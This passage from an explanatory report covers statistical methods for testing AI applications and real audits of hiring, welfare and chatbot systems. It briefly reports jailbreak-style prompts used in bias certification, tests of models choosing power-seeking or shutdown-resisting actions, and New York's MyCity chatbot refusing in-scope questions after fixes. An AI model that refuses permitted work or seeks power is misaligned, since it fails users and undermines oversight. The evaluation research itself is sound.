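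Miller recommends a paired analysis for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for comparing an application before and after a change to its system prompt. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 727 questions by the paper's formulas. The paper gives 969 because it miscalculates the paired variance as 1/9 instead of 1/12.

Running each case several times also helps by averaging out the variation between runs, but it doesn't reduce the variation that comes from which cases the tester chose. Miller gives an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one run per question, two runs reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four runs reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Running 50 questions four times each would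 therefore give twice the variance of running 200 questions once. Reruns make most sense when new cases are expensive, for instance because an expert has to label them.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. In the same example, setting the temperature to zero leaves the variance of a single run unchanged, and the tester can no longer reduce it by averaging repeated runs.

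Separating the two kinds of variation also helps a builder find out what is wrong. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on statistical models that do this, which NIST's *New Report* summarises. In one example, a set of AI models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. In the first task, about a table of penguins, the models tended to get the same questions right or wrong each time. In the second, about logical fallacies, they were less consistent from run to run, but the questions differed less in difficulty. A builder who saw the first pattern could look for what the failing questions have in common. The second pattern would suggest that the application is unreliable across the whole topic.

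### Paraphrases are not new cases

A tester who writes 100 questions in 10 paraphrases each has 1,000 inputs, but not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. If the application doesn't know the answer to a question, it will probably fail most of the paraphrases. Statisticians call such a group of related cases a cluster. If every cluster has *m* cases and the results within a cluster have a correlation of *r*, then:

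equivalent number of independent cases = total cases / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 inputs provide as much information as 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182, independent cases. If all the paraphrases of a question gave the same result, the 1,000 inputs would provide only as much information as 100 independent cases.

Miller measured the effect of clustering on real tests of Anthropic's models. One test has 250 mathematics questions, each in 10 languages. Allowing for the clusters made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions carried about as much information as 700 independent ones. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 3.05 times as large, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

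The same applies to any cases that share a CV, a job description or a simulated customer. Making 100 misspelt versions of each of the 16 CVs in the earlier sweep would give 1,600 inputs but still only 16 CVs. Cases that share a name also form a cluster, as the results for "Greg Baker" showed.

One remedy is to treat the cluster as the unit of evidence, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. The analyst draws questions at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and includes all the paraphrases of each one. They then recalculate the result, and repeat the process many times to see how much the result varies. *evalci* (2026) describes a standalone software library for clustered and paired comparisons, so a builder doesn't have to program the formulas.

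### Uncertainty that more cases don't remove

The choice of grader adds an error that stays the same size however many cases the builder tests. Suppose an application's true pass rate is about 90%, and scores from equally reasonable graders have a standard deviation of 3 points. With 200 cases and one grader, the combined standard error is about 3.7 points. With 20,000 cases, it is still 3.0 points, but the usual formula gives 0.2 because it counts only the uncertainty from the sample of cases.

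Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much uncertainty the choice of grader and prompt adds to test results. In tests of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that also counted these choices, so the real uncertainty was roughly two to three times as large as it appeared.

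In the safety test, three language models graded 141 responses. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 17%. The wording of the grading prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three graders and three wordings instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error but cost nine times as much. Messing's largest design cost 120 times as much as the simplest one and reduced the error by only another 5%.

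The best use of a budget depends on the test. On a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key, the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so adding questions helped most. Messing recommends a small pilot that varies everything at once to find where the variance comes from.

Averaging several graders won't remove an error they share, such as being more lenient with one group's answers.

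### Many comparisons

A significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no real difference. A builder who checks several groups, jobs and types of answer has many chances of a false alarm. With 36 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%, and the average number is 1.8.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each of the 36 is then tested at the 0.14% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the comparisons aren't independent. But the stricter threshold makes real gaps harder to detect. Finding the gap between 50% and 40% with 80% power would take about 800 cases per group instead of 385.

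A builder who can't run that many can choose two or three main comparisons before testing and treat all other results as tentative. If the assistant seems to give lower scores to older women who apply for warehouse jobs, the builder can test that one finding on new cases at the ordinary 5% significance level.

Repeated attempts can produce a false pass. If an application has a 20% chance of passing a test, a team that retries with trivial changes has a 67% chance of at least one pass in five attempts. The final report should therefore include the failed attempts.

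### When no test fails

For serious failures, the builder hopes to see none at all. But a clean result doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the clean result at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/*n*:

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 100,000 uses at that rate |
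|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |

The shop chatbot's rubric allows no invented promises, but a chatbot that passes all 200 questions could still be inventing promises in 1.5% of its replies. That figure also assumes the tests are independent. If the shop runs 100 questions in 10 paraphrases each, and the paraphrases of a question always succeed or fail together, the shop can only rule out rates above about 3%, even with 1,000 clean results.

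IMDA's guidance contains a mistake on this point. It says that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts for each category of risk. At that rate, 10,000 prompts would produce one failure on average, but the average includes runs with several failures and runs with none. The chance of seeing at least one is:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

For 99.99% confidence, the builder needs about 92,100 prompts. Even 95% confidence takes about 30,000.

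At this scale, the grader's mistakes also become a serious problem. With a failure rate of 0.01%, about nine of 92,100 outputs would be real failures. A grader that wrongly failed just 1% of the good outputs would add about 920 false alarms, and people would have to read all the flagged outputs to find the real failures. If the grader also missed 30% of the bad outputs, the builder would need about 131,600 prompts to be as confident of catching at least one.

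### Inputs outside the tested distribution

These calculations all assume that the test cases are a random sample of the inputs the builder cares about. The input distribution is the kinds of input an application receives, or is assumed to receive, and how often each occurs. A bound calculated for one distribution need not hold for another.

NIST distinguishes between a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The second is more uncertain, because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. Some of the 22 models NIST tested differed significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider set. Builders usually care about the wider set, but users may also ask questions unlike any in it.

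Suppose the screening assistant makes no serious mistakes on a random sample of 1,000 typed CVs. In use, 5% of applicants send scanned CVs, which the test didn't include. The most the builder can conclude is:

overall failure rate ≤ 95% × 0.3% + 5% × 100% = 5.3%

The second part allows for the possibility that the assistant fails on every scan. Testing another million typed CVs would reduce the first part almost to zero but leave the second unchanged. Testing ten scans without a failure would lower the overall bound more, to below 2%, because the highest plausible failure rate for scans would fall from 100% to 26%.

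A random sample of last year's CVs would avoid this problem if next year's had the same mix. Any kind of CV that made up at least 0.3% of last year's applications would have at least a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000. But the company might advertise in a new country, or applicants might start writing their CVs with a new tool. The builder can't work out from these statistics how likely such changes are, or how the assistant would respond to them.

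Testers often use simulation to cover unusual inputs, and did so for 10 of the 17 applications in the pilot described in the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). For an anti-money-laundering assistant, for example, Resaro introduced missing values, numerical errors and faulty logic into 100 ordinary queries. This can reveal faults that ordinary queries don't, but someone still chooses the distribution that the simulated inputs come from. A thousand simulations without a failure therefore bound the failure rate only for inputs that the simulator would produce.

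NIST is also preparing more general guidance. In January 2026 it asked for comments on a draft about automated benchmark tests, which covers how to choose objectives, run the tests and report the results. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST accepts that such tests can't meet every objective.

### Certifying a stated distribution

One response is to specify the distribution of inputs and prove something about it. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, ICLR 2025) does this for small sets of prompts that differ only in a person's group, such as a sentence about a profession to complete for a man and for a woman. Each certificate covers one set. A program draws a random piece of text and puts it before each prompt, the model answers, and a bias detector compares the answers. After 50 independent draws, a standard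 formula gives a range that contains the true probability of an unbiased result with 95% confidence.

The guarantee requires no access to the model's internals and no assumption about how the model works. It covers every text the program could have drawn, including the vast majority it never drew. But it requires independent draws, and it applies only to that set of prompts and that way of generating text.

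The researchers tested nine models, all now old, on 250 sentences about professions. With no added text, every model gave unbiased answers at least 99.2% of the time. With random characters in front, the average certified range for the probability of an unbiased answer was about 92% to 100%. With text based on known ways of getting around a model's safety training, the average range was 80% to 96% for GPT-4, 44% to 67% for GPT-3.5 and 22% to 42% for Mistral 7B. The certificates for the same models and sentences therefore differed greatly depending on the distribution of added text.

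Even if all 50 draws are unbiased, the lower limit is only about 93%. Certifying 99% would take about 370 unbiased results in a row. The certificate is also only as reliable as the bias detector, which agreed with people's judgments in 76% of cases. The detector counted refusals to answer as unbiased, so a model could earn a good certificate by being unhelpful.

A company would need a test distribution that resembles its own applicants' CVs, which rarely start with random characters. It could randomly draw a CV from last year's applications and a man's and a woman's name from a list, then check whether the assistant makes the same decision with both names. Decisions can also change between runs when the name stays the same, so the result would understate how often the name makes no difference. The certificate would cover applicants like last year's, with names like those on the list. An auditor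 could at least read that description and object to it, which is harder when a company reports only a pass rate.

### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how likely an input is to produce a bad answer. An input that produces one once in 50 runs and an input that does so once in a million will probably both pass a single test, but the first is much more dangerous. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used such differences in probability to predict failures that would not appear in a small test.

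They first estimated the probability that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour for each test input, by running the input many times or by reading the probabilities the model assigned to particular words. They then fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities to predict how high the worst probability would be in a larger set of inputs.

The curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Suppose that the worst input in a typical set of 100 has a one in 10,000 chance of a bad answer, or 10⁻⁴, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of its size. The method assumes that it will shrink by the same factor with each further tenfold increase:

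| Number of inputs | Probability for the worst input |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴, or 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³, or 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or 2% |

The researchers checked their forecasts against real sets of up to 90,000 inputs. Most of these were attempts to get now-superseded Claude models to give instructions for making dangerous substances. The forecast for the worst input was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 inputs to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

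The average error was much larger than these figures suggest, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must typically have missed by a factor of thousands. A forecast like this could help a builder decide whether to test more, but relying on it as a safety limit would be risky.

In another experiment, closer to a builder's situation, the researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, or 14 points when no system prompt in the small sample had made that answer more likely than not.

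Jones and colleagues assumed that test inputs and later inputs came from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when the distributions differ. They suggest using past queries or a small trial release to get a representative sample, but acknowledge that users may find new uses for a model and that attackers adapt to it. For the screening assistant, a forecast from 1,000 typed CVs could estimate how badly the worst of 100,000 typed CVs would fare, but it could not estimate results for scanned CVs.

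## Trials with real users and records of live systems

In a small trial release, real users supply inputs that no tester thought of. Trials and the records of systems already in use also show how well earlier tests predicted real performance. In several of the best-documented cases, the systems performed worse than those tests had predicted.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

In a randomised trial first posted in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do next, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth, the control group, used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

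The researchers also gave the descriptions directly to the models:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people who used a model did no better than the control group on either question. Participants often left symptoms out of their messages, and they didn't always include a relevant condition in their answers even when the model mentioned one, as it did in roughly two-thirds of conversations.

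When a language model played the patient instead, it named a relevant condition about 60% of the time. Simulated patients did much better than real people, and their results poorly predicted which conversations would fail. The studies described earlier lacked this direct evidence about simulated users.

All three models are now old, and a newer one might ask better follow-up questions. The participants were also imagining an illness, so they couldn't check a detail by noticing how they felt. The trial is still a good example for builders because its control group showed that people did just as well without the chatbot. A test of the chatbot alone could not have shown this.

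A company could run a similar trial of the screening assistant by giving it to a random half of its recruiters and comparing how many qualified applicants each half invites. The analysis should keep every recruiter in their original group, even those who stop using the assistant, because those who continue may be the ones it suits. Each recruiter's decisions also form a cluster. If 20 recruiters read 50 CVs each and the correlation between decisions by the same recruiter is 0.05, the 1,000 decisions carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. Adding recruiters would help more than giving each one more CVs.

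### Amsterdam's welfare model

Few builders of any kind of application have tested as thoroughly as Amsterdam, though it tested a conventional predictive model rather than a language model. The model, Smart Check, calculated a risk score for each welfare applicant from 15 facts, such as their assets and any previous benefits. If the score was above 0.56, the model flagged the application for investigation. Investigators could then ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The 15 facts did not include gender, nationality or age.

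The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
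| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and better on the fourth, which shows that parity measures can conflict in practice. The city chose to equalise the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That measure is also practical for a live system because it requires only the outcomes of the investigations that took place, not the truth about everyone the model did not flag.

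To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones among cases that had deserved investigation, and did the opposite among cases that had not. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

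The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, whereas the original version had been 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

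Lighthouse Reports plausibly attributes the extra investigations to the cut-off of 0.56. It was probably too low for real applicants, because more than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off could have fixed that. It's less clear why the bias changed direction.

Chance could account for part of the change. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. The 95% interval for that 3.3-point gap runs from just below zero to about 7 points, so it would be hard to tell a moderate bias from none with a pilot of this size. But the city could not show that the model was fair either, and it ended the pilot in November 2023. It had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

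The process was still biased after the pilot ended. The city had also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It is hard to say whether the model was worse. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with. A builder can make this comparison by keeping the old process running alongside the new one, at least for a random share of cases.

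Lighthouse Reports also checked full-time parents, a group that the city had not checked. The model was already more likely to wrongly flag them than other people before the reweighting, and the reweighting widened that gap. These findings come from totals that the city calculated for the journalists, and it could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

The Dutch government's public Algorithm Register still carries the optimistic findings from the test of Smart Check. Its entry *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but says that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry does not include the result of the pilot.

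### Four million applications through one vendor

Larger sets of records can reveal gaps that a pilot of 1,600 people would miss. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company pymetrics screened all of these applications by having people play online games. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022, so they describe an older kind of screening than the CV-reading assistant in the running example.

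The games measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of processing. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in pymetrics' database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 meant "recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications were not recommended. The researchers treat this as rejection because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for people to review.

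Earlier tests had been reassuring. pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from every model during training. In a study it funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that they followed this constraint. BABL AI also gave pymetrics a pass in *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), an audit of the models used in 2022, prepared for New York City's law on hiring tools. Across all positions combined, the models had recommended 50.7% of Black applicants, 50.8% of Asian applicants and 55.4% of white applicants. The lower two rates are about 92% of the white rate, above the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule.

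Bommasani and colleagues got a similar result when they pooled their own data. Recommendation rates were 52.5% for Black applicants, 53.3% for Asian applicants, 56.8% for Hispanic applicants and 58.3% for white applicants. But US guidelines apply the rule to one job at a time, so the researchers also tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group only if the group's rate was below 80% of the highest group's rate and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

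By this standard, 10.62% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.32% on Asian applicants. The affected positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as each position's most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have passed.

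The 10.62% figure represents 82 of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, not of all 1,746 positions. The 25.87% figure is a share of applications, while 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one affected position. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), misreports the share of applications as a share of applicants.

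### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor screens for three positions:

| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 300 of 500 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Receptionist | 300 of 500 (60%) | 114 of 200 (57%) | 0.95 |
| Financial analyst | 300 of 500 (60%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 0.70 |
| All three together | 900 of 1,500 (60%) | 276 of 500 (55.2%) | 0.92 |

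The analyst position fails the four-fifths rule, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The combined ratio of 0.92 passes because 80% of the Black applicants applied for the other two jobs.

Pooling can also hide gaps that cancel out, as in the earlier example of warehouse and reception jobs. In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Q&A*, Bana says the data roughly follow this pattern. However, the published counts suggest that dilution, as in the table, matters more. If the gaps mostly cancelled out, many positions should have had adverse impact on white applicants, but only 4 of 877 did.

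Grouping the positions by occupation didn't solve the problem. In almost every broad occupation group, the average ratios for Black and Asian applicants stayed above 0.8. Architecture and engineering was the exception, with a ratio of 0.65 for Black applicants, but that figure covers only eight positions.

### What the hiring records can support

With hundreds of positions to test, some gaps will arise by chance. The correction for multiple tests accounts for much of this, and the results for Hispanic applicants provide a further check. Hispanic applicants sent about 133,000 applications and Black applicants about 155,000, so chance should have produced a similar number of findings for both groups. The tests showed adverse impact on Hispanic applicants in 6 positions and on Black applicants in 82.

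A bigger weakness is that about 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate total adverse impact, because they had to leave out affected applicants who gave no race and positions with too few responses. They are probably right about the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low, depending on how applicants who reported their race differed from those who didn't.

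The records also don't measure how well applicants would have done the job. A low ratio doesn't establish that the employer broke the law, and many applicants lived outside the United States, where different laws apply. The study can't identify the cause, but Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. In one game, for instance, players pop balloons to show how much risk they will take, and people who have been poor may have good reasons to be cautious.

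The researchers got the data from pymetrics under an agreement that did not let the company veto their findings, and few vendors have allowed anything similar. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond when Lichtenberg requested comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026).

The study's other main finding is that 10% of people who applied to four positions were not recommended for any of them. If rejections had been independent across positions, each at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Among the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any, which is only about 21 people.

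Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to employers' reliance on one vendor. They compare it with the field experiment of 83,000 fictitious applications, in which rejections by different employers looked independent. The comparison is inconclusive because the experimenters made their fictitious applicants equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. A weak applicant would tend to do badly everywhere, even if each employer used a different method. Shared games and scores probably add to the pattern, but these data can't show how much.

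### Replaying real chats under different names

pymetrics' models always give the same score for the same gameplay, so the researchers could also see how 939 applicants would have done with each of 495 models. (Every one of them would have got at least 52 recommendations.) Rerunning real inputs is useful for language models too, but their answers vary and a conversation depends on what the user says next.

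Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used this approach at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats. The researchers took the first message of real chats and generated replies as if the user had a different name, such as John instead of Mary. They used only the first message because a different reply might have led the user to write something else next. The study covered six models and millions of chats, with names that suggested one of two genders and one of four racial groups.

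The researchers used another language model to compare the replies, partly so that fewer people would have to read private chats. The model checked for harmful stereotypes, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. To allow for random variation, the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. The resulting net rate is like the net gap in a paired-input test.

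For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% across random English messages. It was higher for open-ended tasks and exceeded 2% for story requests in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in the accuracy or clarity of the replies. They also tested four models before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and found biases 3 to 12 times as large.

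As with political bias, a builder should look at the rate for the relevant task rather than the overall rate. Small changes in wording also affected the results. When a user asked for five simple projects for "ECE", the suggestions leaned towards early childhood education or electrical engineering depending on the user's name. Asking for "some" projects instead of five removed the difference.

The models are now obsolete, so the rates are of historical interest. Even for those models, a low rate may mean that the name was a weak cue, because Tonneau and colleagues later found that models often failed to infer a user's race from a name. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that swapping names can't detect bias connected with how people write or what they ask about. Their language-model grader also agreed less closely with people about racial stereotypes than about gender ones, so the results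 for race are less certain.

OpenAI also used real chats from live traffic for its 2025 estimate of political bias in ChatGPT, described earlier. The method suits any company that keeps logs and has permission to use them. For the shop's chatbot, a tester could take 500 real first messages, add a man's or a woman's name, and generate several replies to each version. Those messages would include the misspellings and odd requests that invented test cases tend to leave out.

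### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions, using information from more than 2,000 city web pages. In March 2024, journalists asked it basic legal questions. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the chatbot told them businesses could take a share of workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. These answers were wrong, though landlords can refuse vouchers in rare cases.

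Earlier that month, a city official had said that the chatbot had gained people's trust. After the reports, the city added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. When a journalist asked the chatbot whether it could give professional business advice, it answered yes. A warning does not change the application's behaviour, so a builder has to test both the warning and the behaviour.

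The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) shows that problems remained almost two years later. In July and August 2025, people asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions. Only 70 of them rated an answer, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The Comptroller reported that 71% of respondents were dissatisfied, and the city replied that negative feedback made up about 2.25% of all responses.

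Both percentages could come from the same 50 ratings, since 50 is 71% of 70 and about 2.3% of 2,200. Neither is a failure rate, because the city's figure is calculated as if everyone who gave no rating was satisfied, and people who rate answers may be unusually annoyed. Some users would also have been satisfied with a confident answer that was wrong.

The city and the Comptroller also disagreed about the chatbot's accuracy. The city said that more than 95% of answers were accurate. The Comptroller replied that the city had divided by the wrong total, and that using the number of questions asked would have given 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The city had also left out answers it had marked as having room for improvement. For earlier tests, the city supplied a one-page summary from 2023, which did not show whether anyone had looked for inconsistent answers.

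The auditors found that wording could affect the chatbot's answers. It gave no useful answer about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but a detailed one for a "5 year old kid". They suggested that people with learning disabilities or limited English might get worse service. This is plausible, but the chatbot also gave different answers when the auditors repeated a question about business waste word for word. They would have needed to run both versions of the summer camp question several times to show that the phrasing mattered.

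New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026, and the city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

### Sampling the logs

MyCity's operators already had what they needed for a better estimate. They could have drawn a random sample of questions each month and had people who knew the rules grade the answers. If 24 of 200 sampled answers had been bad, the estimated failure rate would have been 12%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 17%.

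A random sample is inefficient for finding serious failures if they are rare, so an operator can also read conversations with a warning sign, such as a complaint, a repeated question or a request for a human. The two kinds need separate counts. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month and 500 of them have a warning sign. The operator reads 100 from each kind and finds failures in 60 of those with a sign and 4 of those without:

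overall failure rate = 5% × 60% + 95% × 4% = 6.8%

Simply combining the two samples would give 64 failures in 200, or 32%. The estimate also suggests that more than half of the failures, about 380 of 680, had no warning sign. The estimate has a margin of error of almost 4 points, nearly all from the conversations without a sign. If the operator can read another 100 conversations, most should come from that group.

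The screening assistant's operator also needs to check its rejections, which recruiters don't normally see. In Smith's interview, Bana advises letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage, seeing how they do, and repeating this regularly because jobs change. Suppose the assistant rejects 1,000 people and the company sends 50 of them, chosen at random, to recruiters who don't know the assistant's decision. If the recruiters would interview six of the 50, the assistant is probably turning away about 120 suitable people, though the true number could be from about 45 to 240.

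Checking for a gap every month also raises the chance of a false alarm. The company can respond to the first alarm by collecting more data for that job or group, unless the possible harm is serious enough to stop at once.

Each log entry should also record the version of the model, system prompt and documents, so that the operator can see whether a rise in failures began with an update. Without this record, the operator can mistake a change in who uses the application for a change in its quality, or the reverse.

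### Turning failures into test cases

When a reviewer finds a bad answer, the builder can remove any personal details from the input, write down the desired outcome and add both to the test set. It helps to add close variants. The MyCity question about summer camps, for example, could be added with both word orders, with and without spelling mistakes, and with a different age. It also helps to add related questions that already get good answers, since a fix can make those answers worse.

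MyCity illustrates that last risk. After the first reports of illegal advice, the city improved some of the chatbot's answers but also seemed to restrict which questions it would answer. In 2025, the chatbot was refusing questions about rubbish collection and business licences, which were well within its remit. The city analysed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had failed to answer 23. Such refusals would have counted as an improvement on a test set containing only the questions that had previously drawn illegal advice.

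The pass rate on past failures doesn't estimate how the application performs for users, so the operator still needs a fresh random sample from the logs.

### Measuring group gaps without group data

An operator can sample logs without knowing anything about the users, but a parity test requires knowing which demographic groups they belong to. BABL AI had to leave out 200,486 applicants, around 30% of the total, because their race and gender were unknown. In the longer pymetrics record, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers could choose not to let pymetrics ask.

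Missing answers can hide a gap completely. Suppose that 40% of men and 40% of women state their gender, and that the assistant selects half of those men and half of those women. If it selects half of the remaining men but only 35% of the remaining women, the true selection rates are 50% for men and 41% for women, yet the rates among people who stated their gender are equal. Women who expect discrimination might be less willing to state their gender, so a difference of this kind is plausible.

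One way to reduce the problem is to ask a small random sample of users and work hard to get answers, for instance by explaining the purpose and following up. Answers from 90% of 1,000 people are usually more informative than answers from 40% of 10,000, because the missing people could change the result less. pymetrics asked its questions after the games, which also kept the answers out of the scoring.

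The company can find some gaps without any personal data by comparing failure rates by message language, CV format, job or the country where the applicant trained. If the assistant makes more mistakes on CVs in second-language English, the company can fix that without knowing anyone's ethnicity. It can also replay logged inputs with different names to test whether names affect the assistant's output. Neither method would reveal a gap like the one in the pymetrics data, where scores depended on gameplay and not on applicants' names.

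Analysing each job separately, as the pymetrics study shows the company should, makes small samples more of a problem. A company with 20 applicants per job can calculate the gap within each job and then average the gaps. This avoids pooling jobs with different selection rates, but the average can still hide a large gap in one job. Combining several years of applications for the same job is safer if the assistant hasn't changed.

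An organisation that holds group data can withhold it from the model and still use it for testing. Amsterdam did this with gender and nationality, and could not otherwise have discovered that the bias had reversed. Privacy law prevented the city from giving individual records to Lighthouse Reports, so the journalists wrote the tests, and the city ran them and returned only the totals. This protected the applicants, but the journalists had to trust the city's numbers.

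## Legally required audits and how long their results hold

Lighthouse Reports could check Amsterdam's model only because the city agreed to run its tests. In New York City, *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) requires employers that screen applicants with certain automated tools to publish test results every year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), New York City was the first government to require bias audits of commercial software.

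### What New York City requires

The law covers software that uses AI or statistical modelling to give an applicant a score, classification or recommendation, but only if that output weighs heavily in the decision. Under the city's rules, this means the employer considers nothing else, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Whether the law covers the screening assistant therefore depends on how each employer uses it. It would be covered if recruiters simply followed its answers, but not if they gave its answer the same weight as their own reading of the CV.

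An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop it or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by that of the most-selected group. The result is the impact ratio, which is compared with 0.8 under the four-fifths rule. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample.

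The city's rules include an invented example in which a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 white men, for an impact ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more of the women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still publish the group's size and selection rate.

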